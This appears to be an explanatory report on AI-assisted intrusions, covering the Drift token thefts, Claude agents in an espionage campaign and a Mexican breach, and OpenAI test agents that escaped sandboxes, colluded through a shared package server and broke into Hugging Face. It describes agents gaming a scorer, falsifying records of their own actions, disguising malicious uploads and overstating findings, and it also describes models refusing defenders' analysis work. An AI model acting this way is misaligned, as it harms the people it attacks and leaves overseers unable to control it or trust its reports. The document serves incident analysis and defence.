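A company that needs the connection can restrict what the token permits. In Google Workspace, the Drift Email tokens gave access only to accounts set up to work with Drift. Cloudflare recommends giving every outside application the minimum access it needs and never an administrator's account. For example, a chatbot that only creates new support cases may not need to read old ones.

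Customers can also restrict which internet addresses a token can be used from. Salesloft said that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses linked to the thefts, of which two belonged to rented cloud servers and 18 to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If a customer had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own addresses, Salesforce would have refused requests from elsewhere, even with a valid token. This probably would have blocked the exports the thieves made, although they had also been inside Drift's AWS account and might have found a way to send requests from there.

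Access that expired sooner could have given the thieves less time to prepare. Larsen and colleagues recommend limiting session length, but no practical limit would have interrupted an export that took three minutes. After the theft, Cloudflare began changing the secrets for its connected services every week. About four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the export, so a weekly change on a randomly chosen day would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two.

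That estimate assumes the thieves could not steal the replacement token. Drift would have held that token too, and Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. The thieves also had refresh tokens, which an application uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Access token expiry therefore works only if refresh tokens also expire or the service checks who is using them.

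### Clearing out tickets and warning others

Removing secrets from support cases would have prevented the stolen text from giving access to other systems. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote programs to find credentials in the text, and a company could run similar programs whenever a customer sends a message. Larsen and colleagues recommended that victims use TruffleHog, a free tool for finding secrets. The intruder at Cloudflare used it too, so companies can find and remove many of the secrets before a thief does. The search may still miss a password in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

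Warnings reached some victims slowly. Salesloft published a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the theft. It warned its customers ten days later, on 2 September. Cloudflare could replace its own tokens in the meantime, but only customers could change any passwords for other systems that they had included in support cases. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reported that most affected companies searched their tickets and notified customers whose secrets they found, but could not tell whether they had acted in time.

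Elastic was not told it was affected and began its own investigation after the incident became public. Cloudflare published the intruder's IP addresses and software names so that others could search their logs for them. Such details might have been useful even earlier. Cloudflare would have learned little from the failed attempt to use a customer's token on 9 August, but a similar report from another Drift customer could have revealed the campaign eight days before the thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases.

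## The 2025 espionage campaign run by people with Claude agents

The Drift thieves used ordinary software to copy records and search them for credentials. In September 2025, a month after those thefts, Anthropic discovered a group that was using AI agents for similar work inside other organisations' networks. People chose the targets and gave permission at a few points, and agents running Anthropic's model Claude did most of the remaining work.

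Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that there were up to four and that the US government was not among the victims.

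### Who did what

The human operators built the attack system in advance and entered each target into it. They then reviewed what the agents found and decided whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. A shorter summary by Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six human decisions.

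The orchestrating system divided each operation into technical tasks, gave them to Claude sub-agents, tracked progress and collected the results. One sub-agent might scan a network while another tested a credential or extracted data. The operators presented each task so that it looked legitimate by itself.

Anthropic's description leaves unclear how much of the coordination Claude did. One passage describes Claude as the orchestrating system that split up the attacks, and another as an "execution engine" inside a larger program that kept the records and decided when to start the next stage. The difference matters for defence because a model has to be told something about an attack's aim to plan it, but not to carry out single tasks sent by another program.

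Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He also thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Anthropic could not observe work the operators did outside Claude, so the human share may be higher than the estimate suggests.

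In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a software flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. Even if every hour of agent work needed ten minutes of review, one person could supervise about six operations at once.

### How the findings came together

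GTG-1002's sub-agents could each supply a different fragment, such as a network map, a password or a list of user accounts, and the orchestrating system kept all the fragments. The map shows which systems exist, the password may open some of them, and the list shows whose access would be worth stealing next.

In one successful intrusion, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. Once operators gave permission, agents in the campaign collected credentials, tested them on the systems they had found, and recorded which systems each credential opened and how much access it gave. In one database attack, Claude logged in with a stolen credential, identified the accounts with the most privileges, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

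Claude wrote the results into structured files that listed services, credentials, stolen data and progress. With these files, an operator could resume an attack after an interruption or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic also has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term work. Whoever held the files had everything the sub-agents had found, much like the single all-knowing attacker in security models.

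A sub-agent did not need to know the group's aim or talk to the other sub-agents, so the coalition consisted of the people, unlike in the later break-in at Hugging Face, where agents coordinated without human direction. The people used many Claude accounts, so they looked to Anthropic like many customers, as in a Sybil attack.

Claude kept a separate record for each target. Anthropic has published no evidence that the group used one victim's credentials against another, as the Drift thieves may have done.

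### Credentials that did not exist

Claude often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it had not. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Such errors do more damage when later tasks rely on a shared file. A false password is easy to catch because it fails on first use, but it is harder to notice that a supposedly secret document is public, or that an agent never searched the system it reported as empty.

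In 2025, Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes groups whose agents carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and theft against several victims for hours or days with little human input. People still mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

### What outsiders could not check

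Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost no technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attacker, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. He added that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer.

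Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those partners search their own systems, but it does not help anyone else or let independent researchers check Anthropic's account. Anthropic's 2026 report does publish indicators for several other groups.

Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar is partly reassuring, since existing defences should work against them. Anthropic agrees that the campaign used no fundamentally new methods, but its main claim is that agents reduced the effort needed to use known methods against many targets at once. Beaumont's criticism does not refute that claim.

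The attribution to China also depends largely on evidence that Anthropic has not released. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but this is weak evidence because anyone could imitate that schedule.

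Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested they wanted people to notice. A spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington said China opposes all cyberattacks, and he accused the United States of using the issue to smear China.

Anthropic also misstated the peak speed in its summary as thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

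### Two companies' models in one breach

Investigators had much more direct evidence about a breach of Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The Israeli security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped analyse them, examining more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

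According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusions and to write and run most of the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data. Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach* describes a program that used OpenAI's models to turn files from 305 servers into nearly 2,600 reports, or eight or nine per server. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude to refine the operation. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the attacker learned from the reports which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use.

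Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker compromised at least nine public bodies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records can't each belong to a different resident. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) says more cautiously that the stolen data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Expert Insights describes one hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group, so the number of people responsible is also unclear.

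At a water utility serving the Monterrey area, combining information revealed a new target but did not give access to it. The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to industrial equipment, recognised its importance without being told to look for such systems, and researched ways in. It then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

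The attacker split the work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, so neither company could see all of it. But Anthropic did not need OpenAI's records to recognise an attack. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. The theory of split requests covers requests that look harmless separately, but many of the requests in this campaign did not look harmless even on their own. Both companies say they banned the accounts.

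Attackers can also set up their own access to several models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a campaign from April to June 2026 against a transport organisation, Mexican ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. One of the attackers' servers ran a chat program that lets a user work with several models and compare their answers. The attackers had left the server open to the internet, exposing their scripts and past prompts. Unit 42 infers from the chat program and the trial-and-error scripts that the attackers relied on AI. This evidence is weaker than the files Gambit recovered.

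### Joining old breaches to new ones

The clearest 2026 case of combining stolen data involved one French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In the spring, the activist used Claude agents against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The agents helped the activist get internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions.

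With Claude's help, the activist then built a search engine that joined the newly stolen files to tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. This was record linkage, as in the Weld case, but on the scale of a whole political movement. The search engine converted identity and telephone numbers to a common format so that records from different sources would match. The activist published the result on hidden websites where visitors could look up people connected with the movement by name.

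Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used AI agents for thefts that resemble the one through Drift. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work, according to Anthropic.

### What one provider can see and stop

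Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, described the detection at a December 2025 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The group had spread the attacks across many accounts in parts that often looked harmless separately but formed a malicious pattern together. One of Anthropic's automated systems raised an alarm, and people began to investigate immediately.

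Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also gave other AI companies technical indicators to help them look for similar campaigns. It has since improved its programs for detecting malicious cyber activity and begun work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Anderson cites the campaign as a case where monitoring failed because the attackers split up the work. Monitoring did eventually catch them, but two weeks is a long time when agents can break into a system or copy a database in a few hours.

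Anthropic could see one group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, while each victim could examine only its own network. But Anthropic could not see any other models the group may have used, or what other teams did with the access they received. Stolen credentials also kept working after Anthropic banned the group's accounts, until the victims cancelled them, so warning the victims was at least as important as the bans.

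An attacker who loses access to one model can use another. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account. The activist's software found AI access keys companies had accidentally exposed, then switched among them so its requests blended in with the owners' requests. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group, GTG-50020, tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several providers' models.

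Checking customers' identities does not help against stolen keys, just as it does not help against stolen agents. If the provider bans the account, it also cuts off the genuine customer who owns it. The customer can cancel just the stolen key, and is better placed to notice the theft because it knows which requests came from its own staff and software.

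## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, whereas people had chosen the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign and approved its main steps. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had put each one in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it was supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them pooled credentials, software flaws and stolen data. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended.

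*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as this investigation. Hugging Face had published a timeline in July, based partly on its own logs.

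### Impossible tasks and a shared server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw. To prove success, the model retrieves a "flag", a string of characters that the software protects. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from such work, to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Roughly 95% of those involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

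Some of the tasks probably had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could not solve a task as intended searched their surroundings for another way.

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they all used one internal server, Artifactory, to download software packages. An agent could leave short texts there for others to read. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

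OpenAI's design relied on each agent knowing only what it had found on its own, so this was collusion, even though it began without a plan. It also fits the expanding coalition that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, because any agent that came across the notes could join.

### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers

On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing records of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The agent asked whether anyone had a credential for the site. The next morning, an agent calling itself 38148c found credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, all with permission to upload files. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones, and neither report explains the difference.

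These credentials gave access to ordinary users' accounts but not to Hugging Face's own systems. They were still useful because the agents needed an account to upload anything, and OpenAI has seen no sign that the agents managed to create one.

At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, 19 hours after posting the credentials, 38148c found a flaw. It uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its files, including credentials for the production systems that run the live service. Within half an hour, production credentials were on the message board. Other agents reproduced the technique, and one posted its version for the rest to use.

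An agent in a separate test run then took a production credential from the board and used it to obtain keys to cloud storage. It reported back that the keys worked and said which storage they opened. The agent did not need to find a user account or discover the flaw, because others had already done both.

Hundreds of agents now dropped other projects and turned to Hugging Face. That afternoon, one called JAN183411 used a different flaw to run its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one program on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. According to OpenAI, they eventually:

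- ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying machine
- gained administrator-level access to one cluster and started a program with high privileges in another
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system
- downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, including a 731-megabyte file

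Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. At that point, on 16 July, the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

Agents also broke out of their sandboxes, reached the internet through flaws in the package server, and falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined.

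Hugging Face's timeline of the attack covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). That averages almost three actions a minute, although noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that most of the work fell on a single day. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

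At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the attacking agents stopped running at the same moment, including several of the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down but don't know what it was. Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents.

### Assignments, vetoes and signatures

The agents did much of the work by following assignments. The agent that started the board was running low on budget when a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The first agent gave the newcomer a file of its notes, and the newcomer became the board's main organiser. In its reasoning, the newcomer wrote that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything.

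This organiser sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originally came from the organiser. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents on the board could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

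The organiser mostly directed projects for cheating on the test and played a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY coordinated much of that attack, assigning agents to separate "lanes". Removing any single leader would not have stopped everything.

The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. An agent could tell the others to hold off, claim a job or veto a plan. When the owner of one job stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over, and the owner later thanked it. The rules sometimes failed, as when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky step. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait.

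Anyone could post under any name, so the coalition faced a version of the identity problem that Douceur described. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys for this by the end of the day. The signatures showed that two messages came from the same agent, but nothing showed who that agent was. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

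### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scoring. Some agents therefore left behind a small program to send information about the scoring process to the board. The program could not help the agent that left it, and a fault in it might make that agent fail its task.

An agent called URI23816B took this risk on 11 July. A dozen or more others seem to have offered it advice and files. After it submitted its answer, its program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which later agents used to design better experiments. The agent that first thought of the method removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

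Other experiments could end an agent's run immediately. One agent agreed to try an action that might restart its environment and promised to report back, but never did. The other agents waited about ten minutes, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Some agents recruited others for these experiments, looking for those that had little budget left or had already seen a flag they should not have had. The agents believed that the scorer would reject such a "poisoned" agent whatever it did, so it seemed to have little to lose. One agent tried to delay an experiment it had agreed to, and another pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

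The sacrifices were therefore often smaller than they sound. Even so, the agents shared much more freely than criminals usually do. ShinyHunters and TeamPCP soon fell out over stolen credentials, while Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate. Treating a coalition as one attacker who knows everything may be less of an exaggeration for such a group than for a human gang.

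### What the agents wanted

The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find the scorer's code, or records of earlier tests that would reveal how the scorer worked. They no longer needed the answers to their tasks, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

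This account comes from Wijk and colleagues, whereas OpenAI describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

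The investigators did not check these labels in detail. The two aims also overlap, because the record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and show how the scorer judged it. On this evidence, the scorer was the more common motive, but OpenAI's explanation could still be right for a large minority.

The agents worried that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the scorer made no such check, so any agent could have passed by submitting a generated flag. Hundreds of agents had pooled their findings, yet they based several days of work on the same mistake.

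### In what sense was the attack malicious?

There is little evidence that the agents wanted to cause harm. The motives that Wijk and colleagues list do not include damaging Hugging Face or selling its data. One agent found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it did neither because of the ethical risk. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

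If malice means knowingly doing something without the right to do it, the attack was malicious. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents on the board during this period, more than 90% took part, some only briefly. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents gave their malicious uploads innocent descriptions to make them less noticeable.

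Hugging Face had to cancel credentials and rebuild machines regardless of what the agents intended, but preventing another attack depends on knowing where that intent came from. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, so the intent must have come from something else.

OpenAI traced part of the agents' behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the program and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents tried to probe forbidden infrastructure more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The share of serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

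### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their examples, such as learning about the scorer and building shared tools, come from the projects to cheat on the test. They don't include the break-in at Hugging Face.

The judgement is most convincing for the experiments that ended an agent's run, because a lone agent could not have used anything it learned about the scorer after submitting. The board also kept findings available after the agents that made them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access there.

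The evidence is mixed on how much the break-in depended on agents pooling what they found. The same agent found both the user credentials and the flaw that exposed production credentials, so the first two steps did not require a group. Pooling spared later agents from repeating those steps and let hundreds of them try different routes at once. Fortune quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed at which it can replace failed ones. But a single agent with the same total budget might have got just as far, though more slowly. Nobody has tested this by giving a group and a single agent equal budgets, as *SwarmLeak* did for persuasion.

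The agents also wasted effort by cooperating. One agent predicted when the next wave of sandbox restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the wave came much later. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### What the outside investigators could check

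Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The extra visits changed the findings considerably. OpenAI estimated that the first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After receiving a larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for 99 of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

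OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased many passages, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot check what OpenAI removed.

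The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, including overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

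These limits affect the findings about motives more than the main facts of the break-in. Hugging Face also reported those facts in its reconstruction, which drew on its own logs and on records from a system the agents had used. The findings about motives rest almost entirely on transcripts that OpenAI supplied and one of its models interpreted.

OpenAI also agreed with the investigators which questions they would answer. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how training had produced the behaviour. A commentary republished in OODA Loop's *What Happened* concentrates on the training. It objects that models already shared hacking and cheating methods on a message board during ordinary training, when OpenAI did not have "the excuse" of a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI went on training them on that basis.

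ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI in July to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents. She also found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems.

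### The warning in June

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this first message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

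The agents kept their access until 5 July, when their heavy traffic made the server unavailable and OpenAI took it offline. The company then rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. It also stopped giving new test environments the shared credential that agents had used to gain administrator access. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

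By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started the new board. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the board used a part of the server that required no login. Disabling the shared credential had closed one route to administrator access, but the agents could still leave text on a server they shared.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. After another internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the attack. Neither company understood the whole incident until they compared the credentials, which linked OpenAI's evidence of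 who was responsible to Hugging Face's evidence of what had happened.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It later removed the server from its research sandboxes and locked away the research model. It now requires high-risk agents to run in more strongly isolated environments with two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let them reach the internet.

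The company is also extending monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to page someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. A monitor could have caught many of them individually, without combining evidence from several agents, which it must do when attackers split a task into harmless-looking requests.

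In June, staff received a warning, identified the cause and let the test continue. Faster alerts alone would not have prevented that mistake. The new rule about pausing addresses the decision more directly, but it will work only if staff follow it even when a pause would interrupt an expensive experiment.

OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments on the same kind of test, in which the instructions and software it uses for its coding product cut the models' tendency to break into forbidden systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The result may not apply to groups of agents, which can urge one another to continue. OpenAI plans to train models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels.

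Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done most of their damage over a weekend. The company's AI system had detected the attack by connecting separate warning signs. Staff then tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, and recommends that other companies have a model they can run themselves ready before they need it.

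None of these measures removes the exposed user credentials that the agents started with. Agents in an OpenAI training run had already found six others in May. A company that hosts public files can search them for working credentials, as Cloudflare did with its support cases, and cancel those credentials before an attacker finds them.

OpenAI owned the package server, so it could remove it. Companies have less control when agents communicate through public services. The UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public repositories. Blocking every site where an agent can post would make many ordinary tasks impossible, so companies that give agents internet access also need to monitor what the agents post.
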